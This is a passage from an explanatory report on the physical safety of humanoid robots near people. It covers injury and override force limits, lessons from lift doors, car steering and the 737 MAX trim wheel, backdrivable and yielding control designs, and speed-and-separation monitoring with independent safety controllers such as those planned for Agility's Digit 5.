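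| ISO 13482 revision, public places and homes | Voluntary, in draft | Yes, up to 20 km/h | Clauses on contact, force and stability, though designers still judge avoidability |
| EU Machinery Regulation, all three places | Law from 20 January 2027 | Yes | Enclosure or detection before contact, but few specific rules after it |
| US workplace law | Law | Yes, for employees | The employer's general duty |
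| China's planned standards | Binding once in force | Yes | Requirements not yet written |

### Does risk assessment already cover this?

The case for leaving the rules roughly as they are rests on risk assessment, which designers already have to do and which, done properly, covers people who are weak or slow. Under ISO 12100, designers are to consider users with limited strength, and EU law makes the manufacturer's risk assessment compulsory. Because no standard could list every kind of frailty, it makes sense to rely on an assessor who can look at the actual building and the people in it. Prather and Keller agree that risk assessment is the right way to handle falls. They think existing standards can manage most warehouse risks, with extra guidance for handovers and crowded aisles.

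However, they don't think the method works well enough for balancing robots yet. Assessors have no standard way to measure the risk of a fall or to check that a safety function reduces it, so each manufacturer has to prove on its own that its robot is safe. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) drew on 121 studies and similarly found that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. Most of the studies were about physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

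Better measurements would help, but an assessor could still overlook the person who most needs protection. Suppose two assessors examine a humanoid that delivers meals in a care home. One notes that the staff are trained and carry a remote stop, and rates the danger as avoidable. The other notes that some residents can't get out of bed or call for help, and requires the robot to leave trays outside their rooms. Both can show that they followed the method, but only the second has protected the residents. A rule that made assessors name the people who can't withstand, escape or stop the robot, and explain what protects them, would expose the first assessor's mistake.

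Risk assessment can cover the problem in principle, and it probably works best in a factory, where an employer knows who is on site and can repeat the assessment when the work changes. For a home robot, the manufacturer has to assess the risk before knowing who will live with it. A couple might buy a humanoid when they are both healthy and have a baby crawling around it a year later, and none of these rules requires the couple to reassess the risk.

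## Can robots be kept weak enough for people to override by hand?

Engineers can make a robot weak enough for most adults to override by hand, but only if the robot does light work. Robot rules don't set a figure for how hard a person should have to push. Rules for lift doors, cars and aircraft are more explicit, and their history shows what can go wrong with a manual override.

### Lift doors

A powered lift door may close with a force of at most 150 N. Meekin, in *Investigation into the Closing Force of Passenger/Goods Lift Automatic Power Operated Doors*, calls this a pragmatic limit meant to prevent crushing injuries. The limit also makes the doors weak enough to hold open. Passengers commonly stall a closing door by hand, and Meekin wants warning signs to discourage this.

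The European lift standard also caps the door's kinetic energy at 10 J, according to Avire's *EN 81-20 Standards for Lift Light Curtains*. The force limit protects someone the door is already pressing, and the energy limit protects someone it is about to hit. Ten joules is six times the energy that a blow at the robot standard's chest limit transfers to the body, but a heavy, slow door keeps most of its energy when it hits someone. A 222 kg door moving at 0.3 m/s has 10 J, and by the collision formula for robots it would transfer only about 1.5 J to the chest of someone free to recoil. An 80 kg door with the same energy moves at 0.5 m/s and would transfer about 3.3 J.

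These limits protect people only if someone keeps checking that machines meet them. Meekin analysed 384 measurements from 48 lifts in service and found that 27% of the lifts exceeded 150 N at one or more points. Where the force differed between the top and bottom of a door, it was usually higher at the top, so an inspector who measured only at the bottom could miss the excess force. A humanoid has many more joints and postures to check than a door, and in a home there may be nobody to check them.

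### Steering wheels and autopilots

UN Regulation 79 covers steering in road vehicles. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is based on the principle that drivers can override steering assistance at any time by deliberate action. An amendment from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these regulations, sets a force limit for overriding emergency steering, in which the car steers itself to avoid a collision. The driver must be able to override it with no more than 50 N, about the weight of 5 kg.

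The same figure applies to corrective steering, a form of lane keeping. Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces the test, in which the driver lets the car start to leave its lane. The system steers it back, and the driver pulls against the system while an instrument records the force.

A car's steering motor can usually exert much more than 50 N of force, since it has to turn the wheels of a parked car. The 50 N limit applies to how hard the steering assistance resists the driver, so the motor can still be strong.

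Aviation rules come closest to using the word "overpowerability". The US rule for large helicopters, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024), requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. The rule for large aeroplanes, on eCFR, says the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew apply an override force.

*AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how to meet the aeroplane rule. An autopilot that disengages automatically should do so when a pilot pushes hard enough to show "an intention to overpower the autopilot", but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into the seat. On some aircraft, a force of 25 lb (111 N) at the column or wheel has proved suitable. The FAA has accepted higher forces for certain approaches and landings to reduce unwanted disconnections.

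The pilot's push is therefore partly a signal to disengage the autopilot, after which the pilot no longer has to push against it. The FAA also considers pushes too gentle to disengage the autopilot. During such a push, for example, the automatic trim should not build up an opposing force that makes the aeroplane lurch when the autopilot does disengage. A robot could create a similar hazard if its controller pushed harder the longer someone held its arm back.

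### How the 737 MAX's manual override became too heavy

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could also move the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit. This manual override became important in the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed all 157 people on board.

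The pilots appear to have used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. But the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that on the MAX these switches cut every electric command to the stabiliser, including those from the pilots' own thumb switches. That left the pilots with only the wheel to move it. On earlier 737s, pilots could switch off the automatic commands and keep the electric controls.

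Investigators later used a test rig to measure how hard the wheel was to turn, and a pilots' forum post, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* (2020), paraphrases their results.

| Condition | Force on the wheel | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb (41 N) | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb (67 N) | Possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb (93 N) | Jerky and a strain |
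| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30–40 lb (130–180 N) | Impossible with one hand |

The accident flight was about 2.5 units out of trim, beyond what the rig could reproduce. In a simulator with the stabiliser set roughly as on the flight, testers couldn't complete one turn of the wheel at 220 knots and couldn't move it at all at 250 or 300. Each unit takes 15 turns, so correcting 2.5 units would have taken about 37.

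The Ethiopian investigators concluded that turning the wheel would have taken too much force and too long, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. US and French investigators objected that the report gave too little weight to the crew's actions. They thought the pilots should have used the electric trim more and reduced thrust. Both positions can be right, because an earlier response could have kept the wheel from becoming too hard to turn.

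The emergency itself made the override harder to use. Turning the wheel took three to four times as much force in the worst rig test as on the ground, and even more in the accident. A robot's arm may likewise yield easily when it is empty and the robot is upright, but not when the robot is carrying a box or has fallen against someone, so a test of the override has to include those conditions.

One member of the public suggested that pilots take a yearly strength test. The FAA instead relied on limits in the new software, which compares two sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event, and restricts how far it can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot can always keep control with the column alone. EASA, the European regulator, also accepted the remaining wheel forces in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), on the basis of new procedures and training. It noted that the crews in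 the accidents had not reacted as Boeing had assumed.

### Making the hardware give way

To move a robot's arm by hand, a person has to move its motors too. Gears make this harder. If a motor's spinning part has a moment of inertia J and drives the joint through a gear ratio N, its inertia at the joint is

I = N² J

A gearbox with ratio N multiplies the motor's inertia J by N², so someone pushing at a distance L from the joint feels an extra mass of N²J / L². If J is 0.00005 kg·m² and the person pushes 0.5 m from the joint, a 100:1 gearbox makes the motor feel like an extra 2 kg, while a 10:1 gearbox makes it feel like only 20 g. The motor friction felt at the joint also increases with the gear ratio, and some gearboxes have so much friction that pushing on the arm won't turn the motor. Engineers call a joint "backdrivable" if a person can turn its motor by pushing on the arm.

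With the low ratio, the same motor produces only a tenth of the torque at the joint. The designer can accept a weaker arm or fit a more powerful motor, but with a more powerful motor, the software can again make the arm resist a person.

Tendon drives pull on the joints with cords, much as muscles do, so the motors can sit closer to the body. The moving parts of the arm are then lighter, which reduces the arm's effective mass and the force of a blow.

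A soft covering also helps, but only until the blow flattens it. In the earlier example, a 1 kg hand hits a chest at 8 m/s with a peak force of about 1,250 N. Padding a third as stiff as the chest would halve that to about 625 N, but it would have to compress by 7.5 cm. A thinner layer would flatten completely before then, so the hand would still have to move more slowly.

Limiting the motors' torque helps mainly once the robot is pressing or holding someone, because it caps the force they have to overcome.

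### What is known about NEO

NEO, 1X's 30 kg home robot, combines most of these features. It has tendon drives with low inertia, covered joints that can't pinch fingers, and a body wrapped in a soft polymer lattice. 1X rates the drives as 95% backdrivable but doesn't explain what the percentage measures.

Humanoid Guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* reports 1X's figures for the hands it launched for its NEO robot in 2026. The hands have low gear ratios, between 5:1 and 15:1, and 1X calls them fully backdrivable. Each finger can exert up to 45 N, more than twice the figure for Unitree's optional hand. If 1X's description is right, someone held by NEO could peel back a finger by pulling harder than 45 N, even if the motor kept resisting. Most adults with a free hand could do that, but a small child might not be able to.

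1X also lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. HIC is a score from car crash testing, based on how sharply the head accelerates and for how long. For a steady acceleration of a (in multiples of gravity) lasting T seconds,

HIC = T × a^2.5

An acceleration of 49 g for 0.015 seconds gives a HIC score of about 250. For a 4.5 kg head, that takes a force of about 2,200 N, roughly 17 times the 130 N limit for the skull in ISO's 2016 specification. HIC is meant to predict serious head injury, not pain, so a robot could meet 1X's figure and still hit much harder than ISO's limits allow. 1X doesn't describe how it did the test, including how fast the robot was moving or which part of it struck the head.

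All of these figures come from 1X, and there seem to be no published independent measurements of how hard NEO hits or how much force it takes to move its arm. The Robot Report also cites the company for the claims that NEO's movements are safe and that its drive has "the highest-torque density motors on earth". Such motors would make sense in a design with low gear ratios.

Fortune (2025) wrote that 1X's NEO robot moved slowly and sometimes fell over, and that it did no tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. A 1X employee could control the robot remotely for harder chores. Light arms and padding reduce the harm from the operator's mistakes as well as the robot's.

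NEO's low weight limits how hard it can push someone, but not how hard it can squeeze them. When a robot squeezes someone between its arms, the arms push against each other through the person, so floor friction doesn't matter. The strength of the motors sets the limit instead, and 1X says NEO can lift 70 kg.

### Training a robot to yield

Most control software for humanoids treats a push as a disturbance to resist. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a robot to yield instead. Their program imagines a spring pulling each shoulder, elbow and hand towards its target position, and caps the pull at a chosen threshold:

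limited force = spring force × min(1, threshold / size of spring force)

If the threshold is 10 N and the arm is so far from its target that the spring would pull with 40 N, the program scales the force down to 10 N. A person can then move the arm further without the resistance increasing.

The robot learned this by trial and error in simulation, where springs pushed and pulled on different parts of its upper body. It earned rewards for moving as the capped model predicted. The team based the pushes on recordings of human movement so that the forces on a hand, elbow and shoulder would fit together, as they do when someone takes hold of an arm. They varied the threshold between 5 and 15 N during training, and users can change it while the robot is running.

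The team then tested GentleHumanoid on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, by pushing its wrist with a force gauge. The peak force was 24.59 N with a standard motion-tracking program and 51.14 N with a program trained to withstand strong forces. With both, the robot's torso shifted instead of its arm, which often unbalanced the robot. When the team set GentleHumanoid's threshold to 10 N, the arm yielded at around that force, whatever its posture.

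In another test, the robot hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors. The forces stayed moderate even when the mannequin stood in the wrong place, while under the other programs the robot pressed harder or couldn't complete the hug. With the threshold at 5 N, the robot could also hold a balloon. Under the other programs, it kept squeezing until it lost its balance and dropped the balloon.

These forces are far below the contact limits. A force of 15 N over a realistic contact area for a hug gives a pressure of about 9 kPa, half the 18 kPa researchers measured in strong hugs from children. Actual forces sometimes exceeded the threshold by 1 to 3 N, which hardly matters at this level. But the team measured the hugs on a mannequin, and a struggling person may push in ways the training didn't cover. Lu and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors for more precise control.

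They also present helping someone stand up as a use for the program, with a higher threshold for firmer support. The cap applies to each of the six points separately. Even if all six pushed upwards with 15 N, the total would be 90 N, enough to support about 9 kg, so the person's legs would still have to support most of their weight.

### Putting a limit on energy

Another approach caps energy instead of force. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, modified a common type of controller that makes each joint behave like a spring with a damper. The modified controller adds up the energy of the arm's movement and the energy stored in these virtual springs. As the total E approaches its limit, the controller softens the springs by a factor

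r = 1 / (1 + (E/β)^α)

where β sets the energy at which the softening takes hold and α how abruptly it happens. In simulation, the team used a limit of 1.5 J, with β = 1 J and α = 10. At 0.5 J, r is 0.999 and the arm behaves almost normally. It falls to 0.5 at 1 J and to less than 0.02 at the limit. A small extra term keeps the arm from going completely limp.

A person can also add energy by shoving the arm, which might make it flail. The controller increases damping when the arm moves fast, which slows the arm without pushing it back towards the person. But too much damping would make it hard for a trapped person to push the arm away.

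The team also tried the controller on TALOS, a full-size humanoid, with an energy limit of 0.15 J. When someone pushed the arm at the shoulder, it moved 27 degrees, compared with 11 under the ordinary controller, and took 4.3 seconds to return instead of 1.5. The energy stayed below the limit, but the test was mild, since even the ordinary controller reached only 0.17 J.

The simulation's limit of 1.5 J is close to the 1.6 J that a blow at ISO's chest limit puts into the body. This limit wouldn't make every contact safe, because a little energy behind a sharp point can still puncture skin. The calculation also leaves out gravitational potential energy because it assumes the controller supports the arm's weight, so it doesn't cover a fall. Saqib and colleagues acknowledge that an energy limit may restrict how much a robot can carry, and that the method needs an accurate model of the robot.

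### Weakness that an update can remove

The three programs in the G1 tests ran on the same type of robot, yet the force needed to move its arm ranged from about 10 to 51 N. How easily a person could override the robot therefore depended mostly on its software. A software update could make the arm five times harder to move without any visible change to the robot.

| What makes the robot weak | What can undo it |
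|---|---|
| Low body weight | A heavy load, or a wall to brace against |
| Small motors | Stronger replacements |
| Backdrivable joints | Motors that actively resist the push |
| Soft covering | Wear, removal, or a blow that flattens it |
| Torque cap in software | A fault, a wrong setting or an update |
| Learned yielding | The same, or a situation unlike the training |
| Energy limit in software | The same, or an inaccurate model of the robot |

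Software controls how much force a robot normally uses, up to a maximum set by its hardware. The most dependable design would have motors so weak that a person could escape even if the software commanded full power. Japan's old 80 W threshold at least applied to the motors, which a software update can't change.

Companies have a reason to avoid weak motors. A robot with strong motors and software that keeps it gentle can do light work now and heavier work after an update. But its owner may have let a child play near it because it behaved gently before the update.

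### What a weak robot cannot do

A robot must push up with at least the weight of whatever it holds, so each limit on its force also limits its load. The table shows how much a robot could hold up if each limit discussed here applied to its total upward force.

| Limit | Force | Heaviest load |
|---|---|---|
| GentleHumanoid's highest threshold, at one point | 15 N | 1.5 kg |
| Overriding a car's steering | 50 N | 5 kg |
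| Disengaging some autopilots | 111 N | 11 kg |
| Lift door | 150 N | 15 kg |

Lifting a 20 kg box takes about 196 N, which is above the lift door limit. Lifting a 60 kg patient takes about 590 N. Floor friction limits a small, frail adult's push to about half that, so they couldn't hold back a robot that used its lifting force against them.

The robot could use a low strength limit near people and a higher one when lifting a box. Autopilots offer a precedent, since the force needed to override them can be higher during a landing. But the robot has to identify its task correctly. If it handled 200 objects a day and chose the right limit 99.9% of the time, it would use the wrong one about every five days. Even the right limit for lifting a box could be dangerous if someone's hand were between the box and the shelf.

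Task-dependent limits help least in care work, where the robot needs its strength while it is holding a frail person. It may be better there to treat a push as a signal, as autopilots do. A strong robot could stop whenever someone pushed against it with 50 N, even if that person couldn't overpower its motors. It would have to ignore accidental bumps, and it shouldn't simply let go of a patient who grabs its arm in fright. The push would work like a stop button, and it would fail if the sensors or software did.

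### Whose strength sets the limit

The choice of limit also depends on who has to be able to override the machine. Hot Air's *Boeing's latest 737 MAX concern* (2019) reposted a press report that regulators were worried about whether female pilots, who tend to have less upper-body strength than men, could turn the wheel in some emergencies. The FAA later measured the strength of a range of men and women. According to FlightGlobal, the European regulator required that a single pilot "at the lower end of the human capability" be able to move the wheel with one or two hands in any out-of-trim condition that a reasonably foreseeable failure could cause.

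Even the weakest pilots are trained adults who have passed a medical examination, but anyone who lives in or visits a home may need to override its robot. Designers often set limits so that all but the weakest 5% of adults can manage. If 10,000 homes with three adults each had such a robot, 1,500 of those adults would be too weak to override it, not counting children.

Limiting the robot's force to what a six-year-old can overcome would let far more people override it by hand. If a child that age can push with a third of the 120 N that floor friction allows, the robot could use only 40 N, enough to hold about 4 kg. It could fold laundry and carry plates, but not move furniture or help an adult out of a chair.

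Limits could also vary from place to place. Meekin calls 150 N "a maximum limit, not a target" and recommends that building owners set the force of lift doors as low as they can, taking into account who uses the lift. A family could do the same with a robot, though someone would have to remember to lower the force setting before grandchildren visited. But a baby or a paralysed adult can't push back at all, so no robot that does useful work could be weak enough for them to override by hand.

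## Can sensors and independent safety controllers do the job instead?

Sensors and safety controllers can do much of the job where robots and people only need to pass each other, but much less where they have to touch. A robot that stops before it reaches anyone is as safe for a baby or a paralysed adult as for an athlete, and it can still be strong enough to lift a heavy box. This works only if the sensors detect the person in time and the robot has room to stop.

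### How much distance the robot needs

The method for stopping in time is speed and separation monitoring. Omron's *Collaborative Robots Speed and Separation*, a guide from a maker of safety sensors, gives the basic rule that the robot and the person must never be closer than a protective distance. ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots builds that distance from six parts:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

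- S_h is how far the person walks towards the robot before it comes to a standstill.
- S_r is how far the robot travels while its sensors and controller react.
- S_s is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion allowance, meaning how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor responds.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

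Suppose a robot walks at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 1 second. ISO's default speed for a person whom the system doesn't track is 1.6 m/s, straight towards the robot. The first three parts are then

S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 1) = 1.76 m

S_r = 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m

S_s = 1.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.75 m

These distances add up to about 2.7 m before any allowances. Two thirds of that is the distance the person walks toward the robot while it reacts and brakes.

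This calculation holds even if the person is weak or doesn't notice the robot, but not if they move too fast. If a child runs at the same robot at 3 m/s and the robot starts to react when they are 2.7 m apart, they collide about 0.6 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at 0.7 m/s. ISO wrote its default for workplaces, where running children are rare.

### What happens within arm's reach

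The same sum gives the highest speed the robot may have at each distance. If it always brakes at 1.5 m/s², stopping from speed v takes v/1.5 seconds, and the distance it needs before allowances is

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + v/1.5) + 0.1v + v²/3

The table solves this for v. The last column assumes 0.2 m for intrusion and 0.1 m for each of the two position errors.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed, no allowances | Highest speed, 0.4 m of allowances |
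|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.65 m/s | 1.47 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.18 m/s | 0.97 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.61 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.27 m/s | Standstill |

At 0.7 m from a person, roughly arm's reach, a robot limited to 0.12 m/s would take about four seconds to move its hand half a metre. An arm can usually stop faster than a walking body, but even a hand that moves at 1.5 m/s and stops within 0.2 seconds of braking needs 0.78 m of separation before allowances. This method alone therefore can't let a robot hand someone a tool at a normal pace.

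Designers can have the robot switch to power and force limiting at close range, but this again relies on the person's body withstanding the contact. Omron recommends setting a collaborative robot's maximum speed from ISO's limits for brief impacts. For Agility's Digit 5, the earlier calculation put that speed at only about 0.3 m/s for contact with the chest.

A robot that stops to keep a safe distance can also lose a lot of working time. If people pass close enough to halt it 40 times an hour and each halt lasts 15 seconds, it stands idle for ten minutes of every hour. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, warn that robots that only avoid people may halt or withdraw so often that useful collaboration becomes impossible.

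### Digit 5 and the end of the plexiglass pen

Digit 5, which Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, is the most prominent attempt to let a full-size walking robot work near people at a safe distance, without barriers. The company calls this goal "cooperative safety".

The commercial reason to avoid walls is floor space. Agility's chief business officer told Bloomberg, in a report that Claims Journal carried, that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls, 10 by 20. If he meant feet, each pen takes up about 19 m². A circle with a radius of 2.7 m covers slightly more, about 23 m², but it moves with the robot, and people can walk into it, though the robot slows down when they do.

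智东西 describes three new safety functions. The robot uses AI and several kinds of sensor to monitor continuously for people. It signals with lights and sounds before it moves. A separate safety controller inside the robot triggers a graded response when someone enters the danger zone.

The robot can step out of the way, stop or sit down. Agility's technology chief said the choice depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", as Tangermann reports. Stepping aside is the riskiest of the three if the sensors have missed a second person.

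Agility doesn't seem to have published the distances at which these responses begin or how long the robot takes to stop, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation above for Digit 5. The lights and sounds help only people who notice them and can move, so they should not count as protection for anyone else.

### What has been certified

According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, a test laboratory that OSHA recognises has approved an earlier Digit. Big fulfilment centres require this kind of inspection on site. The approval is an independent check, but it was for a robot that worked behind barriers, so it can't show that Digit 5 reliably detects people.

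Digit 5's person detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer module. NVIDIA describes the module's safety processor as "SIL 3 capable", which means only that the processor is good enough to use in a SIL 3 system (roughly performance level e). The cameras, detection software and legs must also be good enough for the whole system to reach that grade.

| What | Status | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
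| An earlier Digit | Approved | A test laboratory that OSHA recognises |
| Earlier Digit's safety controller | Functions that meet performance level d | Agility; its published statements name no certifier |
| IGX Thor's safety processor | "SIL 3 capable" | NVIDIA |
| Operating software for IGX Thor | Certified to automotive safety standards | NVIDIA, which cites assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland |
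| Digit 5's safety software and AI components | Under inspection, with third-party certification to follow | NVIDIA's inspection laboratory |
| Digit 5's person detection as a complete function | No certificate or performance level announced | Nobody yet |

The inspection laboratory is accredited, but it belongs to NVIDIA, which sells the module and says it leads work on two of the relevant standards. NVIDIA's expertise is useful, and a separate agency has to issue the final certificate, but that agency will start from parts that NVIDIA's laboratory has already assessed. It would be better if the agency also tested for itself whether the robot fails to detect people.

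Agility plans to start selling Digit 5 in late 2027, after the early access period. The robot presumably has to be certified before customers remove the barriers. Agility has a strong incentive to get it certified, since 智东西 reports that the company's orders, worth more than $300 million, depend on the robot meeting its specifications and delivery dates.

### Why the safety controller is separate

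An assessor can watch a traditional factory robot run through its whole program, because the arm repeats the same path. General-purpose AI models can now control robots, as a language model did with Palisade Research's robot dog. Such a model generates the robot's movements as it runs, so nobody can list and check them all in advance.

A separate safety controller avoids this problem because it needs no information about the robot's task. It compares a few measurements, such as the distance to the nearest person and the speed of the arm, with fixed limits, and overrides the main controller if any measurement crosses its limit. Agility Robotics gives this as the reason its earlier Digits have an onboard safety controller, which steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

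According to NVIDIA, IGX Thor's safety processor has its own power, clock and connections, so a crash in the main computer shouldn't stop it. In the company's design for warehouse cameras, this processor runs a finite state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A program with three states (normal, slow and stop) and five yes-or-no inputs has only 3 × 2⁵ = 96 combinations, so a tester can try them all, which is impossible with a large neural network.

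An independent safety controller also makes updates easier to manage, because a company can retrain the box-packing model every month without changing the part that stops the robot.

A separate safety controller is meant to keep learned software out of the safety function. But the controller can act only on sensor data, and detecting people in a camera image takes AI, so it still depends on learned software. If the detector mistakes a crouching worker for a sack, the safety controller will apply its rules for sacks to the worker.

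Repeated images help less than one might expect, because the detector's misses aren't independent. Someone in dark clothes in a dim aisle is as hard to detect in the third image as in the first. If the detector misses a person in one image out of 100, the chance of missing the same person in three consecutive images would be one in a million only if the misses were independent.

NVIDIA's warehouse design tries to address this by monitoring the detector. Another program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike those in the training data, such as a hall where the lights have dimmed. If it finds one of these problems, the system stops using the cameras and falls back on the robot's own safety functions. This should show when the detector is working in bad conditions, but probably not when it is wrong about a single person in an ordinary scene.

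Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a controller which intervenes only at the last moment may act abruptly, or have no safe movement left, if the main controller keeps proposing dangerous ones. This is a serious limitation for a robot in mid-step with a box in its arms, so the main controller has to be cautious as well.

### What can still go wrong

A robot can't keep 2.7 m away from someone it hasn't detected. If the robot in the example is walking at 1.5 m/s when a person steps out from behind a rack 1 m away, they collide about a third of a second later, when the robot has slowed only to 1.1 m/s. To be safe, it would have to approach every blind corner at no more than 0.6 m/s, or 0.34 m/s with the allowances. A large box it is carrying may also hide a child in front of it.

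Wall-mounted cameras can cover areas around corners, and Koetsier reports that Agility's partnership with FORT Robotics is meant to give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. External cameras can also create a new risk. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a driverless forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors register the walls as obstacles. When external cameras show that the loading area is clear, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's own safety functions. This speeds up loading, but anyone the cameras missed would be protected by neither the cameras nor the forklift.

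Restarting is a similar problem. Omron tells designers to decide when a stopped robot may start again automatically and when a person has to reset it. Someone who bends down behind a pallet may seem to have left, and many of the people in the injury record were near a robot when it started unexpectedly.

The 23 m² circle around the robot is bigger than many living rooms, so a home robot would spend most of its time moving slowly or standing still. Homes also make detection harder. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit warns about children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems for learning from such cases. His company has an interest in making that claim, but the difficulties he lists are hard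 to dispute. According to Omron's guide, the instructions should also state the maximum number of people allowed in the space, a limit that families could not realistically keep to when guests visit.

A robot that predicts where people will go can work closer to them. If it predicts that someone will stand still, it can drop the 1.76 m allowed for their walking and keep a distance of only 0.9 m, but it will be 1.76 m too close if the prediction is wrong.

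Pagliarani and colleagues suggest making the robot allow for its own uncertainty. They define a margin for contact force as

margin = 1 − actual force / permitted force

so a 70 N push where 140 N is allowed leaves a margin of 0.5, and a negative margin means the push was too hard. Before each action, the robot makes a pessimistic forecast of the smallest margin it will leave. It acts only if that forecast is above zero, and otherwise does something safer, such as waiting. The designer chooses how often reality may turn out worse than the forecast. At one time in 1,000, a robot that takes 500 actions an hour near people could do worse than its forecast once every two hours. Most of these cases would be harmless, because the forecast usually leaves room to spare, but the forecasts also have to be honest in situations the robot has never met.

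Delayed data increases the distance that the robot and the person need between them. They approach each other at a combined 3.1 m/s, so every tenth of a second of delay adds 0.31 m. A half-second delay in a wireless network adds more than 1.5 m. NVIDIA's warehouse design discards reports that arrive too late, which is sensible as long as the system slows the robot when information is missing instead of assuming the room is empty.

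Separation can't protect people from a robot that has to touch them, for example to steady someone's arm or lift them out of bed. Touch sensors are more promising. The Italian company Generative Bionics has covered its Gene.01 humanoid with a skin that senses force, pressure, temperature and nearby objects, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027. Pagliarani and colleagues add that learned software can help tell a deliberate touch from a collision.

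A robot with a sensor skin can detect that its grip is too tight and loosen it. The skin is less useful against a blow, because the force peaks within a few hundredths of a second. If the skin senses a person 10 cm away, a robot hand moving at 1 m/s has a tenth of a second before contact, which might be enough to soften the impact but probably not to prevent it.

Even after a robot stops, a person may keep walking and collide with it. Omron tells designers to plan for this. Walking into a bolted-down arm hurts about as much as walking into a post, but a legged robot could topple.

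People can tamper with these safeguards, as in the German accident described earlier, where someone had bypassed the safety circuits. A warehouse manager whose robots stop 40 times an hour will be tempted to shrink the safety zone. Cutting it from 2.7 m to 2 m would be hard to notice and, on most days, would cause no accident. An independent controller can refuse settings below a fixed minimum, and a check for blocked cameras can detect tape over a lens, but someone with simple tools and enough time can defeat most safeguards. Attackers could also break into a networked robot remotely, which is why the inspection of Digit's software covers cybersecurity.

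### Is a monitored robot safer than a weak one?

Robot makers have a good argument for monitoring. A weak robot that can't detect people will still bump into them, drop things on them and occasionally fall on them. Even NEO could exceed ISO's chest limit at walking pace. A strong robot that reliably keeps its distance avoids all of this and can do heavier work. In an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* before Digit 5's launch, a speaker for Agility said the robot has to recognise a person as a person, "not a stone pillar", and then cut power to some of its parts. The speaker said this was a hard problem, "but we have solved it".

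Critics reply that a robot's usual good behaviour doesn't show what it will do in the worst case. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of Generative Bionics, makes this point in the interview's headline, contrasting a machine that is "clever on average" with one that is safe in the worst case. He sells humanoids himself, so the criticism also comes from within the industry. Pagliarani and colleagues think a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. According to Claims Journal, legged robots are less predictable than wheeled ones and pose a bigger risk near people.

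Whether sensors can do the job depends on both how often a robot hits people and how likely each hit is to injure them, as a made-up comparison shows. Suppose a weak, unmonitored robot bumps into someone once every 100 hours, and one bump in 1,000 causes an injury, for a rate of one injury per 100,000 hours. A strong, monitored robot hits someone only once every 10,000 hours, but one hit in five causes an injury, for a rate of one per 50,000 hours. The monitored robot hits people 100 times less often but injures them twice as often. If its sensors failed half as often, the two robots would injure people at the same rate.

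The makers could well be right, but only if the monitoring is good enough to make up for the harder blows, and nobody has published figures showing that it is. Engineers can also combine monitoring with limited strength. A monitored robot that is no stronger than its job requires would be safer than either robot in the example.

### The evidence that would settle it

Level d requires a robot to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it takes about three million hours without such a failure to show from experience alone that a robot meets this limit. If there is one failure, it takes about 4.7 million hours. Agility's 65,000 hours with earlier Digits are about 2% of three million.

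Agility says Digit 5 can work for 20 hours a day, so a fleet of 500 could log three million hours in 300 days. But this assumes that the robots don't change. If the company updated the safety software every month, each version would have only 300,000 hours of use. That is enough to show a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, but level d requires a rate ten times lower. This is another reason to keep the safety layer separate, because it can keep accumulating hours while the rest of the software changes. The company would still need to check that the earlier hours apply after any update that made the robot faster or gave it a new job.

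Operating hours also matter less than encounters with people. The hours a robot spends working alone at night provide no evidence about whether it would miss somebody. If a robot meets 20 people an hour, it must miss fewer than one in 20 million of them to stay within the ceiling for level d. A detector that missed one person in 100,000 would perform very well in a demonstration, but its miss rate would be 200 times too high.

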